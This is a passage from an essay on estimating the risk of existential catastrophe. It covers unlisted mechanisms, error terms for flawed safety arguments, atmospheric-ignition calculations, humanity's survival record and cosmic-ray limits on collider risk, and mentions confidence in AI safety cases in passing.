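Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, raises the most important objection here, that "some confirmation" may be negligible. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the confirmation is significant on assumptions that are plausible in a successful research field. That seems a fair defence of physics, where people can check how often theories with no known rivals have gone on to pass their tests. But the defence depends on having such a record, and Dawid and colleagues doubt that anyone could quantify the argument for philosophical theories, which have no record of empirical testing. Claims that a hazard has no lethal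 mechanism are in much the same position. Nobody can count how many past claims of this kind turned out to be wrong, because no one would have survived a clear failure.

Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, come closest to the case of hazards. One everyday argument they want to justify is that it is fine to leave a fan on overnight because there is no good reason to think it dangerous. They adapt the same proof to show that failing to find an argument for a claim can count against the claim. Menon denies that the two cases are analogous. Eva and Hartmann discuss another objection, that the reasoning works equally well in reverse, so the lack of a good argument that the fan is safe should count in favour of danger. They accept that this is an important restriction, and that someone who considers only one of the two missing arguments will usually be ignoring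 relevant evidence.

They mention the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson's view that claims that something exists are special, because the lack of any good reason to believe in green goblins is the only argument anyone needs against them. An analyst might apply the same reasoning to "H has a lethal unlisted mechanism", which is also a claim that something exists. But there can be independent arguments that a hazard has no lethal mechanism, such as a physical law that excludes one or a long record of similar events that did no harm, and the lack of such arguments is relevant too. A new technology with no general argument for its safety is riskier than an old one with a thousand years of harmless use, even if neither has a known lethal mechanism.

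### Continental drift and homeopathy

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, and the same fossils and rock formations occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea for half a century, partly because nobody could say what would push a continent. Wegener suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and from tides, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that they were far too weak. By the late 1960s measurements of the sea floor had persuaded most geologists that Wegener was right about the movement, although they still disagreed about what drives it. (The historian Naomi Oreskes has argued that the missing mechanism mattered less to the rejection than people usually suppose.)

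In homeopathy, by contrast, the lack of a plausible mechanism was a good guide. Homeopaths commonly dilute a substance 1 in 100 thirty times. This leaves one part in 10<sup>60</sup>, so a dose almost certainly contains no molecule of the original substance. Even so, when Klaus Linde and colleagues pooled 89 trials in 1997, the results favoured homeopathy over placebo. But in 2005 Aijing Shang and colleagues compared 110 trials of homeopathy with 110 of conventional medicine. When they looked only at the larger and better trials, the advantage over placebo mostly disappeared for homeopathy but not for conventional medicine.

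The two cases differ largely in how likely a search was to find a mechanism if one existed. Geophysicists in the 1920s knew very little about the Earth's interior, so their failure to find a driving force was weak evidence that there was none. The case against homeopathy depends less on a search. If no molecules of the original plant or mineral are left, it doesn't matter which one the homeopath started with, so the argument also covers remedies that nobody has invented yet.

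The geophysicists had more than an unsuccessful search, because Jeffreys also argued that the Earth's interior was too strong to let continents move at all. That would have excluded every driving force, including those nobody had thought of. But a general argument like this is better than a search only if its premises are true. Jeffreys's premise was false, because hot rock that behaves as a solid during an earthquake can flow over millions of years. John Perry had used the same kind of movement to argue against Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age.

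Continental drift shows that a thing can be real before anyone can explain it, and people who worry about unknown mechanisms sometimes cite it for this reason. But geologists who accepted drift before they had a mechanism were relying on evidence that the continents had moved. Suppose a geologist gave drift a probability of 1 per cent, and then a search with a 30 per cent chance of finding the driving force, if drift were real, found none. The probability would fall to about 0.7 per cent. If the matching fossils and rocks were a thousand times more likely with drift than without it, they would then raise the probability to about 88 per cent, even though the mechanism was still unknown.

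Nobody can have evidence of this kind for an unprecedented extinction, because it has not happened, and if it does, nobody will be left to study it. Unlike continental drift, it gives us no observations for an unknown mechanism to explain, which is a good reason not to expect every neglected danger to turn out like Wegener's theory. But we would lack this evidence whether or not the mechanism existed, so its absence is no reason to think H is safer.

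## The chance that the analysis is wrong

Every estimate of existential risk is conditional on an argument that may be wrong. If Jeffreys had used his argument against continental drift to calculate the probability that continents move, the result would have been tiny. His arithmetic might have been perfect, but the result would have applied only if the Earth's interior were as rigid as he thought, and the interior is less rigid than that.

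Ord and colleagues express this as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument in a risk report is sound. The report gives only P(X given A), but the reader wants P(X), which is

**P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)**

The event "not A" is *argument failure*, a serious flaw in the theory, model or calculation behind the reasoning. The second product, the *error term*, is the part of the risk that comes from argument failure.

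In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The report looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. The reader puts the probability of the catastrophe if there is a flaw at 1 in 1,000 too. The error term is the product of these two probabilities, 1 in a million, so the total is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. A better calculation that lowered the reported risk to 1 in a trillion would hardly change the total.

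The correction matters only when the reported probability is very low. If the reported probability were 10 per cent, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw could change it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Correcting an error could also raise or lower a middling estimate, whereas an estimate of 1 in a billion has almost no room to fall. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, draws the same distinction between the probability a model assigns to an event and the confidence someone should have after allowing for the model being wrong.

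### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts with a *theory* of gravity. They build a *model* by deciding, for example, which planets to include and whether the asteroid's inner structure matters. Then they do a *calculation* to get an orbit. Ord and colleagues divide argument failure along these lines. The theory and the model don't have to be exactly true, only accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's theory often is. The probability that the whole argument is sound is

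**P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given theory) × P(calculation correct)**

The last factor is not conditional on the others because an arithmetic mistake is equally likely whether or not the assumptions are right.

They cite Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as a theory failure and Castle Bravo as a model failure. Calculation errors can be very simple. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Programmers took nine years to notice another error, a bug in a search routine in Java's standard library, because it appeared only with very large lists.

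Ord had already written about theory failure in *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a post on the Practical Ethics blog from shortly before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up. Nineteenth-century physicists would have said there was no chance of an experiment curving space and time, and they had excellent evidence for Newton's theory. Today's physicists know that relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together properly, and Ord argued that the collider operates under conditions where this matters.

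Ord and colleagues estimate how often arguments fail by using evidence from two other fields. One is biomedicine, where Cokol, Iossifov and others studied journal retractions. Journals retracted about 6 papers per 100,000, but the researchers estimated the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower limit, since many papers with serious flaws are never retracted.

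The other source is studies of hospital drug errors. The median study found errors in about 5 per cent of administrations, and 15 to 40 per cent of those errors involved the dose, so about 1 to 2 per cent of administrations had a dosing error. People who write risk reports are probably better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to check it, so Ord and colleagues suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation.

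These figures show that careful people make mistakes, but they are poor guides to any particular risk report. In one sample of retractions, only 62 per cent were due to unintentional errors. A nurse may give the wrong dose because they are tired or misread a chart. One reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009) pointed out that the LHC safety papers had received far more scrutiny than an ordinary paper, but the writers of a safety report may also want a particular answer.

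Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, applies these error rates to the law. He suggests that a court should allow for roughly a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the LHC safety assessment is mistaken. The 1 in 10 figure comes from a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors. It seems too high, because most of these errors were slips in rounding or transcription, which often leave a paper's conclusion intact.

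Mistakes in actual risk reports would be better evidence. Johnson recounts that in 1999 physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future could produce a black hole, but that in 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. Another collider, the RHIC near New York, ran for five years before anyone noticed a gap in its safety argument. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the chance that influenza research causes a global pandemic. They came from the same simple model but differ by a factor of more than 10 million, so at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. These cases aren't a random sample, so we can't calculate an error rate from them, but they do make 1 in 1,000 look optimistic for a new kind of risk.

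### Thirty steps

Long arguments have more places to go wrong. The analysis behind the RHIC safety report needed about 30 steps. If each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is

**1 − 0.9999<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.3 per cent**

Adding the 30 probabilities gives almost the same answer, and the sum is an upper limit even if the errors are not independent. The reported risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation, so even with very reliable steps, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the analysis would be over a million times higher.

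Developers of AI systems face the same problem when they write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case about cyberattacks. Although this part has only seven components, a reader would need 99.3 per cent confidence in each to have 95 per cent confidence in the whole part. A 5 per cent chance of a flaw would be far too high for an argument meant to rule out an existential catastrophe on its own.

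Some errors, however, are too small to change any decision. For example, a mistake in one of the 30 steps might mean that the true limit is 4 in a billion instead of 2 in a billion. The 0.3 per cent figure is therefore useful only if 1 in 10,000 is the chance that a given step contains an error large enough to matter.

### If the argument fails

The total depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, P(X given not A). The table keeps the report's figure of 1 in a billion and the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw.

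| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues accept that nobody has much idea how probable an LHC disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed, so they work backwards from an acceptable risk. Suppose 1,000 expected deaths would be acceptable in a world of 6.5 billion people, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. The probability of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent. They think it would be too bold to assume this without a substantive argument, though a critic could say the same about assuming a higher probability.

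A flaw in an argument for safety also doesn't show that there is danger. If an engineer makes an algebra mistake in proving that a bridge will stand, the bridge will usually stand anyway. Another commenter on Schneier on Security imagined publishing a paper to show that a pink unicorn would not impale him. If 1 in 10,000 papers are wrong, it does not follow that he has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being impaled. When Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for the gap in the RHIC argument, they concluded that the risk was less than 1 in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original limit.

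Johnson grants this point and treats the chance of error as an upper bound on the risk, which is valid because P(X) can't exceed P(X given A) + P(not A). But an upper bound is easy to mistake for an estimate, as Reason magazine did when it headlined its report on a 2008 talk by Ord *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. In a correction, Ord put his overall estimate of disaster from the LHC at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, this implies a probability of disaster given a flaw of between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* made much the same mistake, reasoning from how often majority views in science are overturned to a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy us.

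Suppose a million experiments are proposed, each with a convincing safety report, and exactly one of them would destroy the world. The report on that experiment must be flawed. If 1 in 1,000 of the other reports are flawed too, there are about 1,001 flawed reports, only one of which covers the lethal experiment. P(X given not A), the probability of disaster given a flawed report, is then about 1 in 1,000.

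These are the numbers in Ord and colleagues' example. But if 1 in a million experiments of this kind is lethal, we should already have put the risk at 1 in a million before anyone wrote a report. The reports didn't change the estimate because we assumed a lethal experiment was as likely as a harmless one to get a convincing safety report.

If physicists writing a safety report on a lethal experiment would discover the danger 99 times in 100, a convincing report lowers the risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million. The probability of disaster given a flaw then falls to about 1 in 100,000. The 99 in 100 is a kind of detection power, but for the whole safety assessment rather than for a search for new mechanisms.

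We can ask how often hazards of this kind are lethal and how likely the assessors were to notice, instead of guessing P(X given not A) directly. Neither question is easy, but people can use evidence to address them.

Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The probability in their example would then be 0.9 × 1 in a billion + 0.1 × 1 in a million, or about 1 in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure. This is a good answer to general doubts about the formula, but it doesn't help someone who accepts the formula and thinks 1 in 1,000 is far too high for P(X given not A).

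### Dropping a pencil

Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, which runs the LHC, was at Ord's talk. According to Reason, he objected that he could apply the 1 in 1,000 "to everything". Ord replied that the analysis should apply only to experiments that pose an existential risk, and not to those whose results people could correct later. This doesn't quite answer Mangano, because the dispute was about whether the LHC posed such a risk.

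A third commenter on Schneier on Security made the objection by inventing the "pencilet". On this theory all matter would really prefer to be pencil, and dropping a pencil fast enough would convert the whole universe. Suppose physicists' arguments against pencilets have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and pencilets have a 1 in 10 chance of being real if so. Dropping a pencil then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. (The commenter put the expected deaths in the millions. With 6 billion people it would be 60,000, so this was also a calculation error.)

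Ord and colleagues agree that nobody can completely rule out a disaster from dropping a pencil. But there is no plausible mechanism by which dropping it would destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The expected losses balance, so the method gives no reason to forbid either choice.

This reply uses the phrase "no plausible mechanism", but it doesn't assume that the risk is low just because nobody can think of a mechanism. What matters for the decision is

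**P(X if we act) − P(X if we do not act)**

Even if the two probabilities are unknown, their difference is zero if we have no reason to think either is larger. This is a reasonable view of dropping a pencil, because people have done it countless times, doing so creates no unusual conditions, and any far-fetched story about dropping one has an equally far-fetched counterpart about holding on to it.

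The symmetry no longer holds when there is a reason to expect more danger on one side, which may be a specific mechanism with some theory behind it, as with black holes at the LHC. Johnson criticises physicists who compared this worry to the minuscule chance, allowed by quantum mechanics, that the collider would produce dragons. That kind of chance applies equally to cigarettes and pencils, whereas the collider's critics were worried about what was new in this machine.

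A hazard can also break the symmetry without a known mechanism. Farms, cities and borders developed in a fairly stable climate, so unknown effects of rapid warming are more likely to do harm than unknown effects of avoiding it. Similarly, a laboratory is more likely to start a pandemic by engineering a contagious virus than by not engineering one, even if nobody can describe a complete pathway to extinction. But we can infer only which option is riskier, and the difference in risk could still be as small as one in a trillion.

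Inaction can also be dangerous. One commenter suggested that humanity might someday need a technology that depends on the LHC's discoveries, and might go extinct without it. This is a fair reason to estimate the risks on both sides, but the two risks need not be equal just because both are above zero. Ord and colleagues write that their method could lead to wrong conclusions only if decision theory itself were flawed. That claim is too strong, because a sound method can also give wrong conclusions if the estimate of P(X given not A) is bad.

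### Independent arguments

A second safety argument can support the conclusion if the first fails. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues praise the LHC's black-hole analysis for offering three arguments, each meant to hold even if the previous ones are wrong.

A second argument adds less assurance if it shares an assumption with the first. If two arguments rely on the same theory, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the theory is wrong in a way that invalidates them both, then the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 10,000.

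A second convincing safety argument lowers the risk only if people would have had trouble producing it for a lethal experiment. Suppose that every experiment in the imaginary set of a million has two convincing arguments. Both arguments would be flawed for the one lethal experiment and for about one harmless experiment. The probability of disaster if both arguments fail is therefore about a half, and the total risk is still 1 in a million. But if people trying to produce each argument for a lethal experiment would have noticed the danger 99 times in 100, independently, the risk falls to 1 in 10 billion.

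So it matters who writes the arguments. Johnson notes that all five members of the LHC's safety assessment group came from CERN's own theory division. John Ellis, a CERN theorist, called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". He meant that evidence from cosmic rays had already settled the question. But a reader who doubts that evidence will learn less from a review by someone who regards it as conclusive.

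Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and having a "red team" of devil's advocates challenge the experts who make the assessment. They also suggest checking whether a model correctly predicts smaller, more common disasters. They think such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. Barrett and colleagues similarly want outsiders to look for flaws in AI safety cases, and suggest that diverse arguments for the same claim might make it easier to reach high confidence.

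### Counting an unlisted mechanism once

An unlisted mechanism is one way a risk analysis can be wrong, so it is easy to count the same danger twice, once in the residual probability, P(U), and again in the error term.

Whether this happens depends on whether A is about the total risk from hazard H or only the risk from the listed pathways. Suppose a report concludes that the total risk is 10 in a million. If the report omits an important mechanism, its argument is unsound, so the error term already includes the danger from that mechanism. But if the report claims only that the five pathways it lists have a combined probability of 10 in a million, it can be correct even though a sixth exists. The sixth then belongs in P(U), and the error term covers only mistakes about the five.

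Suppose mistakes about the listed pathways add 20 in a million to the risk, and unlisted pathways add 100 in a million. The total is about 130 in a million however we divide it. Someone who used an error term of 120 in a million, which covers both, and then added P(U) would count the unlisted pathways twice and get 230 in a million.

For mechanism-by-mechanism analysis, it is usually clearer to keep the two apart:

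**P(X) = P(L given A) × P(A) + P(L given not A) × P(not A) + P(U)**

Here L is a catastrophe by a listed pathway, and A means that the analysis of those pathways is sound. The Castle Bravo designers' mistake, for instance, belongs in the error term because it concerned harms they had already considered. If an overlooked process opened a new pathway, the risk from that pathway would belong in P(U).

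A risk can also look too high if the list of ways to survive it is incomplete. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that lists four ways humanity might survive powerful AI, such as a ban on developing it. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working after the previous ones fail, the chance that AI destroys humanity is 6.25 per cent. Adding a 50 per cent chance of some other way to survive halves this to about 3.1 per cent. If "some other way" is really four separate ways, each with a 50 per cent chance, it falls to about 0.4 per cent.

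Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the unknown possibilities a probability, or even a range. The example does show that we can't derive a probability from ignorance alone, and the same is true of P(X given not A). But nobody has to give each of the four new ways 50 per cent. Someone who thought carefully about "some other way" as a whole could divide its probability among the four, so that the total wouldn't grow as more ways were listed.

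Some published estimates already allow for the author's own doubts. Beard and colleagues found that 45 per cent of the sources they reviewed relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They describe earlier work by Halstead on climate change as presenting considerable evidence and then a subjective conclusion, with no specific method for getting from one to the other. If an author has already raised a figure to allow for overlooked pathways and mistaken models, a reader who adds a full error term will count those doubts twice. The reader therefore needs to know whether an estimate is a model's output or the author's overall credence before correcting it.

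## Limits on risk that do not depend on the mechanism

If a thousand people have crossed a frozen lake today and nobody has fallen through, the risk to the next person of about the same weight is small, whatever might make the ice give way. But those crossings are weak evidence that the ice would hold a lorry.

A *mechanism-independent limit* is an upper limit on risk that comes from a record like this one, or from a general law, without estimating the risk from each pathway. It applies to the sum of P(L) and P(U), so it is the most direct answer to the worry about missing mechanisms. But people may apply a law to cases it doesn't cover, and a record is useful only if the next exposure is similar enough to the earlier ones.

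### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, when a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to plan the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked whether the explosion might ignite the air. The bomb would work by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but Teller was worried about *fusion*, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse readily only at extremely high temperatures, but the bomb would make the air around it very hot. If nitrogen nuclei in that air began to fuse and heated the next layer enough for its nuclei to fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone.

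Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case against this in a secret Los Alamos report in 1946, the year after the first test. Instead of tracing the ways a reaction might start, they compared how fast the heated air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe the main loss. The nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which emit it as X-rays, and these escape because air is transparent to them. Since energy is conserved, the reaction can spread only if

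**energy gained from fusion per second > energy lost to radiation per second**

If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out however it began.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made assumptions that overstated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that two nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough to overcome their repulsion, and that every fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the most energetic of the likely reactions. They called the ratio of energy losses to energy gains the "safety factor". It falls as the air gets hotter. In a passage that Wiescher quotes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, they put it at only about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV.

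That margin remains even with deliberately exaggerated inputs. It would be thin if the inputs were best guesses. A temperature of 10 MeV is also more than 100 billion degrees, whereas a bomb heats the air to a few million. In the 1950s Alexander Zucker and others at Oak Ridge measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei and found it less likely than the report had assumed.

The argument covers any way of starting the reaction, but not every mechanism, because the physicists had to list the nuclear reactions that could supply energy before they could add up the gains. They considered nitrogen fusing with nitrogen and nitrogen reacting with hydrogen from steam. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the physicists omitted a reaction in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere this way. The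 reaction releases only about 0.6 MeV, so omitting it didn't undermine the argument, but omitting a more energetic reaction could have.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also left open a distant possibility that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself, and they asked for further work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated the conditions needed for ignition and ruled it out for the atmosphere. Igniting the oceans would require about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded. These figures give a much better idea of the margin than the figure of 1.6 does.

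People often attach a probability to this episode. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Arthur Compton, who had directed the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. She wrote that he would have stopped the test if the chance of destroying the world had been above 3 in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure. The Los Alamos report contains no estimate of the risk, nor any result from which to derive one. (Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure as 1 in 3 million, which is nine times smaller.)

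Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes Bethe as saying, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The article also raises doubts about Buck's interview with Compton, because many of her quotations match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably gave the figure, since he never corrected it.

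Bethe was right that the energy-balance argument does not produce a small probability such as 3 in a million. But someone deciding in 1945 whether to go ahead also had to allow for the possibility that the argument was flawed. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. So 3 in a million could have been a reasonable credence for a cautious outsider, even though nobody could have calculated it.

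### Humanity's survival record

Few hazards are simple enough for an argument from energy balance, so analysts more often have to rely on a record of past exposures. Suppose disasters of some kind happen at random, and let m be the number we should have expected during the whole record. Then

**P(no disaster in the record) = e<sup>−m</sup>**

This is 37 per cent if m is 1, and 5 per cent if m is 3. A record with no disasters is therefore good evidence that m is below about 3, but hardly any evidence that it is below 1.

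Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall applied this to human extinction in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping it out each year, m would be about 14, and the chance of surviving this long would be less than 1 in a million. They conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly lower than that. They think it is probably also below 1 in 87,000, which would have given us a 10 per cent chance of surviving this long.

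These limits cover asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural dangers nobody has thought of, but they are not very low. Even 1 in 87,000 per year is about 1 in 870 per century. Counting the roughly two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed lowers the limit to about 1 in 870,000 per year, or 1 in 8,700 per century. But several species in that genus died out, including the Neanderthals, so the longer record shows only that at least one species always survived. Neither record is much use for limiting the risk of unrecoverable collapse, because complex societies are only a few thousand years old.

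A survival record can't support a limit on yearly risk far below one divided by its length in years. For example, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a yearly risk is below 1 in a billion, we would need about three billion years without a disaster. Physicists have records that long for the risk from colliders.

### Cosmic rays and colliders

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some carry far more energy than any collider can give a particle. They have been hitting planets, moons and stars for billions of years. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, some should have been destroyed already, and this inference doesn't depend on how the destruction would happen.

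The LHC's safety assessment group estimated in 2008 that cosmic rays have already produced as many collisions on Earth as about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes would. By the formula above, the Earth's survival is good evidence only that one programme has less than about a 3 in 100,000 chance of destroying it. The Sun's surface area is about 12,000 times the Earth's, so cosmic rays have produced as many collisions there as roughly a billion programmes would. If the same process would destroy a star, the Sun's survival lowers the limit to about 3 in a billion. Other stars can lower it further, because astronomers would notice if too many were exploding.

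However, the products of the two kinds of collision can differ in speed. A cosmic ray strikes something nearly at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving forward at high speed. In a collider, two beams meet head-on with nearly equal momentum, so some products may hardly be moving. Anything slower than about 11 kilometres per second could not escape the Earth's gravity. If a product is dangerous only when it comes to rest inside matter, cosmic rays could have been making it for billions of years without harm, because each product flew straight through or broke apart while slowing down.

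This was a problem for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that it would make a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. For a disaster to happen, Kent says, strange matter would have to be stable, negatively charged strangelets would have to be possible, and the collider would have to make one. The strangelet would then have to survive being slowed by collisions and absorb one nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first half of this list convincing, but two groups also looked for evidence that didn't rely on theory alone.

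Wit Busza and colleagues based their limit on the Moon, which has survived for 4.5 billion years with no atmosphere to protect it from cosmic rays. Arnon Dar and colleagues based theirs on cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where some of the products would be moving slowly. Strangelets made this way would end up inside stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae, and astronomers see too few supernovae for this to be common. The table gives the limits Kent reports for ten years of running RHIC.

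| Evidence | Upper limit on the probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths if the risk equalled the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, least favourable assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Supernovae, rapid destruction of the Earth | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Supernovae, destruction within a billion years | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

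The expected number of deaths is for a world population of 6 billion. The limit based on the Moon changes by a factor of 500,000 depending on the assumptions about how collisions would produce strangelets.

### Kent's criticisms

Kent stresses that these numbers are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. Each group reasoned that if the risk were above some level, we should have seen something that we don't see. The risk could still be zero, and it is exactly zero if current theory is right. A high limit may mean only that the evidence is poor, so the table does not show that RHIC was likely to kill anyone.

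But Kent thinks that when a limit is meant to reassure us without help from theory, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were as high as the limit allows. He believes that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 120 expected deaths, is at least as bad, provided that society is no more willing to gamble with many lives than with a few. Alvaro de Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent's argument is stronger, because any analysis of risk has to account for how bad the outcome would be.

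The physicists had also misread their own results. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their limit on the risk is 2 in 100 million over ten years, so over 500 million years it allows for one expected catastrophe, or a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Busza and colleagues originally described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed such remarks and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. By then the US government had given its approval, which Kent understands was based partly on the original version.

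In a note added in 2015, Kent points out that the limits based on the Moon are weaker than they look. Busza and colleagues set them at the level where m, the expected number of dangerous strangelets in the Moon's lifetime, is 1. At that level, the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. A limit with 95 per cent confidence would be about three times as high.

Kent's most serious criticism is that neither group gave a level of confidence for its assumptions. Their calculations depend on how fast strangelets would move, how they would interact with nuclei and how long they would last, but nobody has observed one. The chance that their arguments are flawed could therefore be far larger than the risk limits they calculated. The theoretical arguments are not an independent check on those limits, because a mistake in the theory could undermine both.

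Kent also considers how low a limit should be, starting from British policy on nuclear waste. By his account, the policy did not accept a yearly risk above about 1 in a million of killing roughly five people. Scaling this limit to 6 billion people gives a maximum annual risk of about 10<sup>−15</sup> for a catastrophe that kills everyone. Counting future people as well, and assuming that 10 billion live at any one time for the next billion years, lowers the maximum to about 10<sup>−22</sup>. Kent accepts that the second figure is controversial.

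The first figure depends heavily on the policy Kent started from. Radiation standards are unusually strict, and a standard based on the risks people accept from road traffic would be much more lenient. Kent concedes that an experiment's benefits might justify a higher risk, but adds that the risk would then be acceptable rather than negligible.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which a new risk is acceptable if it is below the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 10<sup>−9</sup> per year. Kent is unpersuaded by this comparison with natural risk. He notes that almost everyone alive today will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed an extra 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying that it barely changed the total number of deaths.

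### Black holes that would stay in the Earth

The problem of slow products came up again with the LHC, because in some theories with extra dimensions of space it could create microscopic black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano studied this in 2008, in the paper that Ord and colleagues praise for its layers of argument.

Physicists expect such a tiny black hole to evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably start with an electric charge, because it would form from charged particles. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would interact strongly with ordinary matter and stop inside the Earth and the Sun, which have both survived.

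Suppose instead that the black holes don't evaporate but do lose their charge. Those made by cosmic rays would then pass straight through the Earth, while a few of those made by the LHC might stay. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow. In many of the theories, it would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left to shine. In the others, it might grow fast enough to matter, so for these they looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. A black hole stopped inside such a star would consume it much sooner than it could consume the Earth. But astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old, including some with magnetic fields weak enough to let cosmic rays reach them. The growth rates that would endanger the Earth are therefore inconsistent with these observations.

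This argument is strong, but it is less general than the simple argument from cosmic rays, which covers any harm that a high-energy collision could do, provided that the products' speed doesn't matter. To deal with slow products, Giddings and Mangano had to analyze a mechanism by describing how one particular kind of object would move, stop and grow. The old white dwarfs are also some evidence against other slow products that would consume matter. The strength of that evidence depends on whether a white dwarf would stop those products too, which we can't calculate for something nobody has described.

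### Records that only survivors can read

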